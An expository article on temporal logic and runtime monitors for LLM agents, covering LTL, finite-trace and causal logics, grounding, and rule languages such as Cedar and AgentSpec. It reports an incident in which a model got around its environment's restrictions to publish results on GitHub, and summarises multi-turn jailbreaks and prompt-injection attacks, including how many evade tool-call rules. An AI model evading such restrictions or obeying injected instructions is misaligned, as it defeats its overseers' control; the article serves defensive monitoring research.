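# Specification languages for AI safety: invariants, temporal rules and runtime monitors

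## What temporal logic says about the behaviour of a system

A specification language is a notation for stating what a system may and may not do, precisely enough for a program to check. Temporal logics are specification languages that deal with order in time. They add operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic, so one formula can cover everything a system does during a run. Computer scientists took up temporal logic in the late 1970s to reason about operating systems and other programs that run without stopping. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to LLM agents, which are large language models that act in steps by calling software tools and reading the results. A tool call is one request to a tool, containing the tool's name and its arguments.

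Suppose that an online shop runs such an agent for customer service. The agent can check who a customer is, look up orders, issue refunds and send messages. The shop sets it three rules:

- **R1.** The agent looks up no order before it has identified the customer.
- **R2.** No refund exceeds $100.
- **R3.** A confirmation follows every refund.

The call "refund $140" breaks R2 regardless of what comes before or after it. The call "look up order 5512" breaks R1 only if the agent has not already identified the customer, so an observer has to check what came before it. A refund of $40 is allowed in itself, but the agent breaks R3 if no message follows the refund.

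Many rules that people want for agents depend on history in this way. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, observe that a harmful sequence of calls can rarely be recognised from any single call. A money transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion can be dangerous because nobody approved it.

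OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it got around the restrictions on its environment and submitted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access because of this and similar incidents. It restored limited access after adding several safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

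The Slack instruction is a rule of R2's kind, since one look at the GitHub post reveals the breach. OpenAI's better argument comes from another incident, in which each step could pass as acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome that no one would have approved. The company concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough for models that run this long. Its evidence for the new safeguards is thin. When staff replayed a small set of past cases, the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions. OpenAI also doesn't describe its monitor as working from formulas, so the account is a good reason to want rules about sequences but doesn't settle how best to write them.

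### From rules to formulas

Writing such a rule down starts with a record of what happened. A *trace* is the ordered record of the events in one run. An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at each position of the trace, such as "the agent issues a refund here". A well-behaved session in the shop might leave this trace:

| Position | Event | Propositions true here |
|---|---|---|
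| 1 | The agent verifies the customer's identity | identified |
| 2 | The agent looks up an order | lookup |
| 3 | The agent refunds $40 | refund, amount ≤ 100 |
| 4 | The agent sends a confirmation | confirm |

Although "amount ≤ 100" involves a number, it is either true or false for any given refund, so the logic can treat it like any other proposition. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles amounts and counters this way in a system for supervising agents. The system's checker evaluates each comparison using the current call and the stored state of the session, and the temporal operators apply only to the resulting true or false values.

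*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a *property* as a set of allowed traces. A single run satisfies the property if it lies in the set. A whole program has the property only if every run it can produce lies in the set, which is a far stronger claim and takes far more work to establish. An *invariant*, such as R2, is the simplest sort of property. It is a condition that must hold at every position and that an observer can judge from that position alone.

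Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the standard language for defining such sets. It is "linear" because it looks at one sequence at a time, where branching-time logics consider a tree of possible futures. The literature on agents leans heavily on temporal logic. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking what agents do and found that 13 of them rest on some form of it, more than on any other formalism. The grammar of LTL fits on a line:

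φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p stands for any atomic proposition, ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The line means that a proposition is a formula, and that anyone who already has formulas can build bigger ones with the connectives shown. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) follow from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. What remains is to fix when a formula holds at position i of a trace:

- **X φ** ("next") holds at i if φ holds at position i + 1.
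- **φ U ψ** ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at i or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from i up to that point, not counting the point itself.
- **F φ** ("eventually", the F standing for "future") holds at i if φ holds at i or somewhere later. It is shorthand for "true U φ".
- **G φ** ("always", from "globally") holds at i if φ holds at i and everywhere later. It is shorthand for ¬F¬φ: φ always holds if its negation never turns up.

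A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first position. For R1 it is convenient to have one more operator, which looks backwards. **O φ** ("once") holds at i if φ holds at i or at some earlier position. It belongs to past-time temporal logic, a close relative of LTL. With it the shop's rules become:

R1: G(lookup → O identified)

R2: G(refund → amount ≤ 100)

R3: G(refund → F confirm)

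On the trace in the table, R1 could fail only at position 2, because "lookup" is false everywhere else and an "if … then" with a false condition holds automatically. At position 2 the agent looks up an order, and "O identified" holds because "identified" was true at position 1. If the first two events are swapped, the trace contains the same four actions, each still legitimate in itself, but R1 fails because the lookup at position 1 has no identification at or before it. If the last event is deleted from the original trace instead, R3 fails. Kekatos and colleagues use the same form as R1 for their rule that a destructive action requires an approval at some point in the past.

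The English glosses leave out details that matter. If the agent issues two refunds and then sends one confirmation, R3 holds, because F requires only that some confirmation come after each refund, and the same one can serve for both. A shop that wants one confirmation per refund has to tie each message to a refund number, which requires a logic that extends LTL with data. Replacing F with X would give G(refund → X confirm), which requires a confirmation as the very next event, so whether the rule holds depends on what counts as an event. In the system of Xiao and colleagues, only the agent's own actions count. A tool's reply adds information to the call that prompted it, so it cannot come between a refund and its confirmation.

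R1 can also be written without the backward-looking operator, as (¬lookup U identified) ∨ G ¬lookup, which means that either no lookup happens until the customer is identified, or no lookup ever happens. The first part alone is stricter than R1, because U requires that identification eventually happen. The agent would violate it in a session where the customer asks only about opening hours and never needs to be identified.

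Whether R1 needs the past depends on what each position records. Dantas and colleagues give the example G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids access to data at any position where the agent lacks authentication. If every position carries an up-to-date flag for "authenticated", that formula is an invariant and can be checked at each position without looking at earlier ones. But the flag now stands in for the history, so the rule is only as reliable as the software that sets and maintains it.

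### Safety and liveness

R1 and R3 both need the sequence, but they fail in different ways. The agent breaks R1 at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. R3 has no such moment while the run continues, because the confirmation may still come. Leslie Lamport described these two classes of property in 1977 as *safety* and *liveness*. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does.

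Alpern and Schneider defined both precisely. They work with infinite traces, and treat a run that stops as one that repeats its final state forever. Let P be a property.

- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a finite prefix such that no continuation of that prefix lies in P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite prefix whatever has some continuation that lies in P.

R2 is a safety property because no continuation of the prefix that ends with the $140 refund can satisfy it. Every invariant is a safety property for the same reason. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example of an account balance that never drops below zero. R1 is also a safety property, but it is not an invariant in the event-by-event form above. Its hopeless prefixes are those that end in a lookup with no identification so far. Alpern and Schneider give a similar example, first-come-first-served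 service, where the bad thing is to serve a request while an earlier one still waits. Looking at a single act of service doesn't reveal that violation either.

R3 is a liveness property because, whatever the agent has done so far, a confirmation followed by no more refunds would satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider call this form "leads-to", meaning that an event of one type must eventually be followed by an event of another type, and they class it as liveness as long as the second event is possible at all. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property. For example, "A confirmation comes within two events of every refund" is permanently violated once two events follow a refund without a confirmation. In practice, the end of a customer's session also acts as a deadline. Xiao and colleagues keep a rule of R3's form open while the session lasts and record a failure if the session closes without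 the response. Versions of LTL for finite traces have this kind of deadline built in.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, the over-strict formula ¬lookup U identified combines a safety requirement, that no lookup happens before identification, with a liveness requirement, that identification eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

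Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. S consists of the traces whose finite prefixes all have a continuation in P. Let L consist of the traces in P and all traces outside S. Any trace in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection of S and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

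The same paper shows that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has more than one state, so the split into safety and liveness is not the only possible one. It is useful because each half has its own method of proof. One proves safety by showing that every step preserves some condition, and liveness by finding a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink for ever.

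### From proofs to monitors

Eight years earlier, Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) had set out both methods and proposed temporal logic as the language for stating what to prove. He adapted it from tense logic, which the philosopher Arthur Prior had introduced in the 1950s to study sentences about past and future. Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, which are correct if the output fits the input. An operating system, however, normally keeps running and has no final output. According to *Time of Time* (2010), the paper became a landmark because Pnueli recognised that a program's endless behaviour was itself something to reason about.

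Pnueli sorted specifications by the number of moments in time needed to state them. Invariance, which means that a condition holds in every state the program can reach, needs one. He called the two-moment kind eventuality, which means that whenever one situation arises, another follows at the same moment or later. His standard example was an operating system that eventually grants each request, which has the same form as R3. R2 needs one moment, and R1 and R3 need two. He thought a rule of fair queueing between two users needed four. He did not address how long a response takes in milliseconds or seconds, which later logics covered.

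To prove an invariant in Pnueli's framework, one shows that the condition holds at the start and that every possible step of the program preserves it. This is ordinary induction, and it requires a full description of the possible steps. In *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1981) developed the approach for programs with several processes running side by side.

During the 1980s researchers automated much of this work with *model checking*, whose early literature includes a 1981 paper by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson. In the procedure Dantas and colleagues describe for LTL, an engineer first supplies a model of the system, consisting of a finite set of states, the transitions between them, and a list of the atomic propositions true in each state. The model checker then negates the formula and turns the negation into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly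 the traces that violate the formula. It combines this machine with the model and searches the combination for a run that both allow. Any such run is a counterexample that the engineer can read. If an exhaustive search finds none, every run of the model satisfies the formula.

Exhaustive checking is difficult because each yes-or-no variable in a system can double the number of states. Twenty such variables allow more than a million states, and real software has far more than twenty. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) identifies this state explosion as one of the practical limits that keep model checking out of many large applications.

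Runtime verification, which grew into a field of its own from about 2000, does not require a model of the whole system. It generates a *monitor* from the same kind of formula and uses it to check the events of one actual run. According to Sánchez and colleagues, this makes the method incomplete, because the monitor checks only the runs that occur, and usually only the beginning of a run that might continue. If the shop's agent handles a thousand sessions and never breaks R1, the monitor has established R1 for those thousand traces. If someone could supply an accurate model of the agent, a model checker would establish R1 for every session the model allows.

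We lack that accurate model when the system includes a large language model. Ferrando (2025) lists the obstacles in *Watchdogs and Oracles*: language models are stochastic, so the same input can lead to different actions; their developers keep updating them; and their internal reasoning is opaque. He concludes that formal verification before deployment is impractical for these components and that monitoring at runtime is the natural substitute. *Watchdogs and Oracles* is a vision paper and does not test this claim, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, takes a similar view. It judges that static verification of a whole pipeline containing a language model is impractical at present, and treats runtime verification as a complement to static verification.

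Dantas and colleagues add a reason specific to agents. A check before execution needs the complete plan, but an agent that chooses each call after reading the result of the last one doesn't have one. A monitor can check the agent's actions one at a time as they arrive, though it cannot judge actions that the agent has not yet produced. Some researchers still apply model checking to agents, for instance by treating the language model as a component that might return anything. The value of such a proof depends on how well the formal model of the surrounding system matches reality.

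A monitor also does not make the language model any less opaque. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) limits the guarantees of runtime verification to visible operations at the points where a check is installed, and he warns that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval. For the shop, this directly affects R1. If the agent writes "I have identified the customer", the proposition "identified" should stay false until the identity service returns a match.

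## How an AI agent's run becomes a trace that can be checked

*Grounding* means deciding which atomic propositions hold at each event of a real run. R1 depends on the value of "identified", but temporal logic can't determine whether the identity service has returned a match. If that value is wrong, the verdict is wrong even when the formula is correct.

Suppose an engineer at the shop grounds "identified" by searching the identity service's reply for the word "match". The test works until the service replies "no match found" and the monitor records the customer as identified. The agent can then look up orders for the rest of the session without breaking R1. Anyone who reviewed only the formula would miss the mistake.

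### Grounding a refund by hand

Xiao and colleagues describe grounding in detail for their supervision system, which they call ContrAgent. They have a stake in it, since two of the three authors list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation and ContrAgent derives from that company's open-source software. For each event, the system works through five steps:

1. It intercepts the event. When the agent proposes a tool call, a hook in the agent's software catches the call before the tool runs.
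2. It extracts the fields, which are the tool's name, its arguments and, once the tool has replied, its result.
3. It updates its memory of the session. Counters hold running quantities, such as the number of refunds so far. Context keys hold facts that later events need, such as the caller's identity or the source of a document.
4. It evaluates each proposition.
5. It passes the true and false values to the checker that tracks the formula.

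Each proposition is a test P(s, a, c), where s is the state of the session, a is the record of the current action, and c is a fixed parameter such as a dollar limit or a text pattern. The answer depends on nothing else, so the same action in the same state always gets the same answer, and no language model takes part. Rule writers choose from a fixed vocabulary of tests, which includes these:

| Test | True when |
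|---|---|
| Call(T) | the agent calls tool T |
| ArgHas(T, f, p) | argument f of tool T matches pattern p |
| OutHas(T, p) | the result of tool T matches pattern p |
| Match(f, k) | field f equals the value stored under context key k |
| Perm(Q) | the caller holds permission Q |
| Num(T, f) ≤ c | the number in argument f of tool T is at most c |
| Cnt(T) ≤ c | the session contains at most c calls to tool T |

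Now take position 3 of the shop's session. The agent has identified the customer and looked up order 5512, and it proposes the call issue_refund with the arguments order = 5512 and amount = 40. The monitor raises the refund counter from 0 to 1 and runs the tests:

| Proposition | Test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| refund | Call(issue_refund) | true |
| amount ≤ 100 | Num(issue_refund, amount) ≤ 100 | true |
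| lookup | Call(look_up_order) | false |
| confirm | Call(send_confirmation) | false |
| identified | OutHas(verify_identity, "status: match") | false |

"Identified" is false here because this event is not a reply from the identity service. This does not violate R1, because the operator O also covers position 1. The checker never receives the number 40. Amounts and counters can grow without limit, so excluding them keeps the checker a finite machine.

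The monitor can check R2 before any money moves, because the tool's name and arguments exist before the tool runs. It can test a result only after the tool returns one. If the monitor rejects a proposed call, it removes the call and its counter update from the trace, so a refused refund doesn't count against a later allowance.

The shop still has to decide whether "refund" means that the agent asked for a refund or that the payment went through. Under the first reading, R3 requires a confirmation even when the payment failed. The trace and the rules also need to use the same units. If the payment tool takes amounts in cents, a $40 refund arrives as 4000 and the monitor reports a violation of R2 that never happened. If the agent pays out $140 as two refunds of $70, the monitor correctly reports that R2 holds, because R2 limits single refunds. To catch the split, the shop would need a running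 total and a rule that limits it.

For tests this simple, the evidence suggests that grounding rarely goes wrong. Xiao and colleagues took 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, and corrected the monitor's value for the most influential proposition, which was whether the agent's main action had succeeded. The share of unsafe runs that the monitor caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They attribute the quarter it missed to violations that their rules don't cover. The experiment corrected only one proposition, in a setting where tools return clearly labelled results, so I would not extend the result to propositions about what people write.

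### How a wrong value becomes a wrong verdict

The effect of a grounding error depends on where the proposition appears in the formula. In R1, G(lookup → O identified), if the monitor wrongly records "identified", then "O identified" stays true from then on and the monitor misses every later violation in the session. If the monitor misses a real identification, it reports a violation at the next lookup although the agent did nothing wrong. By contrast, missing a lookup can hide a violation, and recording one that didn't happen can raise a false alarm.

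Even a small error rate can make a false alarm likely over a long run. Suppose a rule of the form G ¬p forbids p throughout, and the test for p wrongly fires at 1% of positions, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in n positions is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a run of 10 events and 63% for a run of 100. A comparison of tool names will hardly ever err at that rate, but a system that has to interpret language might easily do so.

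### Propositions that need judgement

Many conditions that matter in a conversation are not recorded in any field of the trace. "The user is in distress" and "the reply gives harmful detail" both depend on what the words mean. A developer can ask a language model to judge them, but its answers may vary from one attempt to the next. The developer can instead write fixed rules for text, which give the same answer every time but may fail when someone phrases the same thing differently.

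Two systems from 2026 apply temporal rules to conversations. TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues, uses past-time temporal logic. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as enforcing constraints on the conversation up to the current point. Past-time rules suit this because nothing the user says later can change whether the rule holds now.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model past its safety training, that an attacker spreads over several turns. It treats each user message and the reply to it as one position in the trace, and describes that position with 15 atomic propositions. Some concern the user's message, such as whether it sets up a harmful objective. Others concern the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or is an effective refusal. Others summarise the history, such as whether an earlier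 objective is still active.

Li and colleagues had to choose how much each proposition should cover. They settled on facts that someone can check separately, and they store the text that triggered each one. With a broader proposition, such as "this conversation is a jailbreak", the formula would only repeat the judgement of the program that set it, while propositions that recorded scattered keywords would miss paraphrases. They also control what information each proposition may use. SpecGuard evaluates the user-side propositions before it considers the reply, so a bad reply cannot change the label on the question that prompted it.

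A SpecGuard formula describes a forbidden pattern, so a match raises the alarm, whereas R1 to R3 describe permitted behaviour. A formula can take the form F(p ∧ X q), which means that p holds at some turn and q holds at the next. Four of the ten specifications concern a single turn, and six concern neighbouring turns. An objective from much earlier can affect the result only because a history proposition keeps a record of it, as an "authenticated" flag does for a login.

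Every specification also requires the assistant to have given substantive help, so an alarming question followed by a refusal doesn't match any of them. This requirement guards against false alarms but makes misses more likely. If a pattern needs three facts and the system finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard detected multi-turn jailbreaks better than representative open-source guard models while keeping false positives under control. A detection score for the whole system mixes grounding errors with gaps in the specifications, so a developer can't use it to decide which to fix. SpecGuard has no trained detector of its own and sets its propositions by fixed rules, so an auditor can replay an alarm from the stored evidence and get the same result, though a fixed rule can make the same mistake every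 time.

### Carrying doubt into the formula

A yes-or-no proposition does not record how sure the judge was. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, by Herd, Kelly and Stolle, presents a method that keeps this information. It is intended for systems with noisy perception, such as autonomous vehicles, but needs only evidence for and against a proposition.

In Subjective LTL each proposition has an *opinion*, made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A base rate a gives the probability to assume before any evidence arrives. From r observations in favour and s against, one computes:

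b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W, often set to 2, controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks. The expected probability of the proposition is b + a·u. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the opinion about "the customer is in distress" could develop like this:

| Observations for / against | b | d | u | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
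| 1 / 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 / 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 9 / 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A probability of 0.5 could mean either that there is no evidence or that eighteen observations conflict. The difference matters because the shop's agent could ask the customer another question if it had no evidence, but one more answer probably wouldn't settle the matter if it already had eighteen conflicting observations.

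The monitor evaluates "not", "and" and "or" by arithmetic on opinions. For F and G, it *fuses* the opinions from successive positions into one and compares the result with thresholds set by the rule's author. F φ counts as satisfied once the fused belief in φ is high enough, and later evidence cannot undo that verdict. G φ counts as refuted once the evidence against φ is strong enough. Until the relevant threshold is reached, the verdict is inconclusive.

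Different methods of fusing opinions can give different results for the same trace. Herd and colleagues constructed an 80-step example in which belief that a situation is safe starts high, drops suddenly and then recovers. They required belief to stay at 0.8 or above. "Always safe" held under cumulative fusion, which adds up observations as independent evidence, but failed under consensus and compromise fusion, which balances agreement against conflict and let the fused belief fall below the threshold. They regard the choice of fusion method as part of writing the specification and offer no default.

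That makes the choice explicit, but the paper's traces are synthetic, so they don't show which method works best for a real agent. Cumulative fusion could give badly wrong results if a developer asks one language model the same question ten times and counts the answers as ten independent observations. Fusion also assumes a condition that persists, such as a customer's distress. It would be a poor way to check R2, because a hundred small refunds are no evidence against one large one.

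### Several agents and no single order of events

Subjective LTL deals with uncertainty about whether something is true, but a record can also leave it uncertain when something happened. *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, by Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, considers a recorder that stores values without their exact times. It gives past-time LTL three truth values because such a record doesn't always show whether a formula is true or false.

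When several agents work at once, each agent's own events have an order, and each message is sent before it is received. Chains of these steps give a *causal order*. If no chain connects two events on different agents, neither could have influenced the other. Any log that lists one before the other adds an order that isn't causal, and better clocks would not change that.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the consequences with a team of agents that reviews code. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the Committer receives the report. The TestRunner then finds a failure in a later check and sends an update, but the Committer has to decide before the update arrives. A monitor that reads one log sorted by sending time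 finds the failure listed before the decision and blocks the merge, even though the Committer could not have known about the failure.

Causal Past Logic evaluates a rule from the position of the agent that has to decide. The formula @A(φ) means that φ holds at the latest event of agent A that is causally visible from here, and @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event. The logic also uses the past-time operator S ("since"). φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some position up to now and φ has held at every position after it. Part of the Committer's rule is:

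@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

This requires a pass with no later failure or restart, as far as the Committer can know. A separate condition, `@TestRunner.candidate = candidate`, ensures the result belongs to the version now up for merging. Without it, an old pass could allow code to be merged even if someone had changed it since the test.

To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a *vector clock*, a list that counts how many events of every agent lie in its causal past. It also keeps the latest known truth values and variables that the rules need. Agents include this information in their messages, and the receiver uses the clock to tell which facts are newer. Bollig proves that each agent's local calculation gives the value the logic's definition requires, and has checked the main theorem in Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

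In the example, the Committer follows its rule and merges code that fails a test. Checking the rule can show whether the agent acted properly on the information it had, which is the right question when assigning blame. A team that mainly wants to keep broken code out might prefer to make the Committer wait for a final report.

The causal reading can also be stricter than checking a shared log. Suppose the shop uses one agent to identify customers and another to look up orders. R1 then becomes lookup → @Identity(O identified), evaluated by the agent that looks up orders. If the identity agent finds a match one second before the lookup but its message hasn't arrived by then, the session passes a check of the shared log. It fails the causal rule, as it should, because the other agent looked up the order before receiving the customer's identity.

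Such a rule is less reliable in two cases. If an agent has received no information from Security, any comparison with Security's status evaluates to false, so "not (status = critical)" is true before any scan has taken place. Bollig avoids this in the example by requiring an explicit "cleared". The causal order also includes only messages that the monitor tracks. If two agents exchange information through a shared file outside the framework, one may have information that it has not received according to the clock.

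### What the trace leaves out

A monitor can only check what is recorded in the trace. Xiao and colleagues tested how much this matters by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads through its tools, such as an email or calendar entry. The monitor checked each recorded tool call as if the agent had just proposed it.

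The main rule blocks a call with side effects if its target is both untrusted and outside the set of targets that the task permits. ContrAgent compares text and treats a target as untrusted if its value, or a domain name inside it, appears in a tool's output but not in the user's message. The comparison fails when the model rewrites the value. CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's plan before execution, instead labels every variable in the plan by origin, and a value computed from several others gets the least trusted label among them. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this marks some harmless values as untrusted, so the system may block safe plans.

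Across runs of 22 language models, ContrAgent's rules cut the pooled attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8% on legitimate work. Xiao and colleagues wrote these rules without knowledge of the attacks, which makes the result more credible. However, they took the permitted targets from the benchmark's reference solutions and default environment, and a shop has no reference solutions for future customers' requests. The replay also counts an attack as stopped at the first block, whereas a live agent might try something else.

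They report a lower figure, 1.7%, for rules they extracted from the recorded attacks. They scored those rules on the same attacks and held none back for testing, so the figure measures how well the rules fit known attacks, not how well they would perform on new ones.

On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the ContrAgent rules written without knowledge of the attacks lowered attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%. In AgentDojo's published results, attack success was 6.84% with a defence that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools. The agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks with either defence. ContrAgent's advantage was speed, at 0.16 milliseconds per call compared with roughly 500 for the other defence.

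Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others took effect in the text of its answer. Even a well-written rule about tool calls has nothing to check in these cases. In the remaining 18%, the attack led to a tool call, but every argument was a legitimate value, so there was no untrusted target for the rule to block.

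## Languages for writing safety rules about agents

Even with a correctly grounded trace, the shop still has to choose a language for its rules. Several languages used for agents can express only R2 directly. For R1 and R3, someone has to write code that tracks the session and passes the result to the rule.

### Rules about the current action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for intercepting what an agent does. Their first example is for an agent that can move its user's money:

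```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to make a transfer, the system runs the test `is_to_family_member`, and if the answer is false, the user has to confirm the transfer. Every AgentSpec rule has the same three parts:

- The **trigger** is an event. It can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings, the end of the agent's task, or something specific to the domain, such as a car detecting a pedestrian.
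- The **check** is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each is a test that a developer supplies, or the negation of one.
- The **enforce** part names one or more responses. The system can ask the user, make a language model re-examine the step, run a particular action, or stop.

For R2, the shop would use the trigger `issue_refund`, the condition `!amount_at_most_100` and the response `stop`. The condition describes when to step in, so it is the opposite of what R2 requires. The grammar has no "or", but two rules with the same trigger have the same effect.

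R1 looks just as short, with the trigger `look_up_order` and the condition `!customer_identified`. But AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so a developer has to program `customer_identified` to search the session's history or read a stored flag. For R3, the shop can use the event that marks the end of the agent's task as the trigger. The rule would then send a confirmation if `has_unconfirmed_refund` is true, but other code must have kept a list of refunds and crossed off the confirmed ones. All three rules can be written in AgentSpec, but in R1 and R3 the part about time is in ordinary code that a reader of the rule doesn't see.

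Access-control languages ask whether a particular caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource. One of them is Cedar, which Amazon's cloud division released as open source in AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can now place a gateway between an agent and its tools that evaluates every request against Cedar policies. With shortened names, R2 looks like this:

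```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

The gateway denies any request that no policy permits, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar returns the same decision for the same request regardless of what happened earlier. Cedar can therefore enforce R1 only if the shop's software adds a field such as "identified" to each lookup request. Cedar cannot enforce R3, because it acts only when a request arrives, and an agent that forgets a confirmation sends no request.

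Because a Cedar decision depends only on the request, automated reasoning tools can analyse the policies, for example to prove that no combination of them permits a refund above $100. AWS also proves properties of a formal model of Cedar's engine and tests the real code against that model. Neither kind of analysis can show that the "identified" field is correct.

Datalog, a rule language from database research, works from a table of facts. If the shop stores each event with its position in the session, it can write R1 as follows, reading ":-" as "if":

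```
identified_before(T) :- identity_match(S), S < T.
violation(T) :- lookup(T), not identified_before(T).
```

The shop still has to store the history, but one log serves all its rules, so it doesn't need a separate flag for each. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves. For example, a rule can define a value as "derived from" a document if the agent computed it from the document or from another value derived from the document. Such a rule can track untrusted data through any number of steps, which an LTL formula over a fixed list of propositions can't do.

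R3 is awkward in Datalog because "not" means the fact is missing from the table. "No confirmation follows this refund" is true right after every refund, including those the agent is about to confirm. The shop would have to wait until the session closed to run that rule.

*RvLLM* (2025) applies rules to a language model's answers instead of its actions. Experts write their knowledge of a field in a language called ESL. The system works out how the specification applies to the case at hand, then reasons by forward chaining, applying rules to known facts and adding each conclusion to those facts. It looks for contradictions with the answer and asks the model a follow-up question when it derives something new. In the shop, such a system might catch a message telling a customer that $140 is within a $100 limit.

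The tests of *RvLLM* covered violations of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act, number comparisons, and inequalities. None of these tests involves the order of an agent's actions, so the good results are no reason to choose ESL for R1 or R3. The paper lists ESL's limited expressiveness and single reasoning strategy as weaknesses.

### Temporal operators on runs that end

Temporal operators refer to other positions in the trace, so R1 and R3 no longer need separate code for the history. But LTL is normally defined over infinite traces, and a customer-service session ends. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied the version for finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The operators keep their meanings but refer only to positions up to the last one, n. For example, F φ holds at i if φ holds at some position from i to n, and X φ holds at i only if i <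 n and φ holds at i + 1.

R3 now requires a confirmation after each refund before the session ends, as the shop wanted. At the last position, X φ is false for every φ, even one that is always true, so finite-trace LTL often includes a *weak next*, which holds automatically there. If a session ends with a refund, G(refund → X confirm) fails, but the same formula with weak next passes.

Some familiar formulas mean different things on finite and infinite traces. On an infinite trace, G F confirm requires confirmations to keep occurring forever. On a finite trace, it requires only that the last event be a confirmation, because F confirm can hold at the last position only if that event is a confirmation, and it then holds at every earlier position too. F G confirm has the same meaning on a finite trace, but on an infinite one it makes the stronger requirement that every event from some point on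 is a confirmation. An engineer who copies a formula from a textbook on non-stop systems may therefore get a different rule from the one in the book.

Finite-trace LTL also can't express some kinds of counting, such as "the session contains an even number of refunds". Linear dynamic logic, which De Giacomo and Vardi's paper also covers, can express them because it adds regular expressions, though few safety rules need them.

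Past-time LTL has its boundary at the start of the trace instead. In Forge, a modelling tool for teaching, the operator for "the previous position" is false at the first position whatever formula follows it. Forge's documentation also notes that past operators add no expressive power to LTL but can make a constraint shorter. Suppose the shop wants a manager's approval for every refund, with each approval good for one refund only. Writing Y for "previous" and S for "since", it can use:

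G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve))

This formula requires an approval before each refund, with no other refund in between. The Y starts the check one position before the refund, because the current refund would otherwise violate ¬refund. A forward-looking version has to state the condition twice, once for the first refund and once for each later refund.

Past operators alone can't express the promise in R3 at the moment of the refund, but they can check it when the session closes:

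G(close → ¬(¬confirm S refund))

The part in brackets is true if the agent has issued a refund and sent no confirmation since. The rule works only if closing the session is an event in the trace, preferably one the monitor can hold back.

### Matching data across events

Suppose the agent identifies a customer named Ana and then looks up an order that belongs to Ben. R1 holds, since the session contains an identification before the lookup. The propositions "identified" and "lookup" don't record whose identity or whose order is involved. First-order temporal logic replaces them with relations and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). The shop can then require that the order belongs to the customer it identified:

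G ∀o ∀c (lookup(o) ∧ owner(o, c) → O identified(c))

Here o ranges over orders and c over customers. The same method ties each confirmation to its own refund, numbered r, which the original R3 could not do:

G ∀r (refund(r) → F confirm(r))

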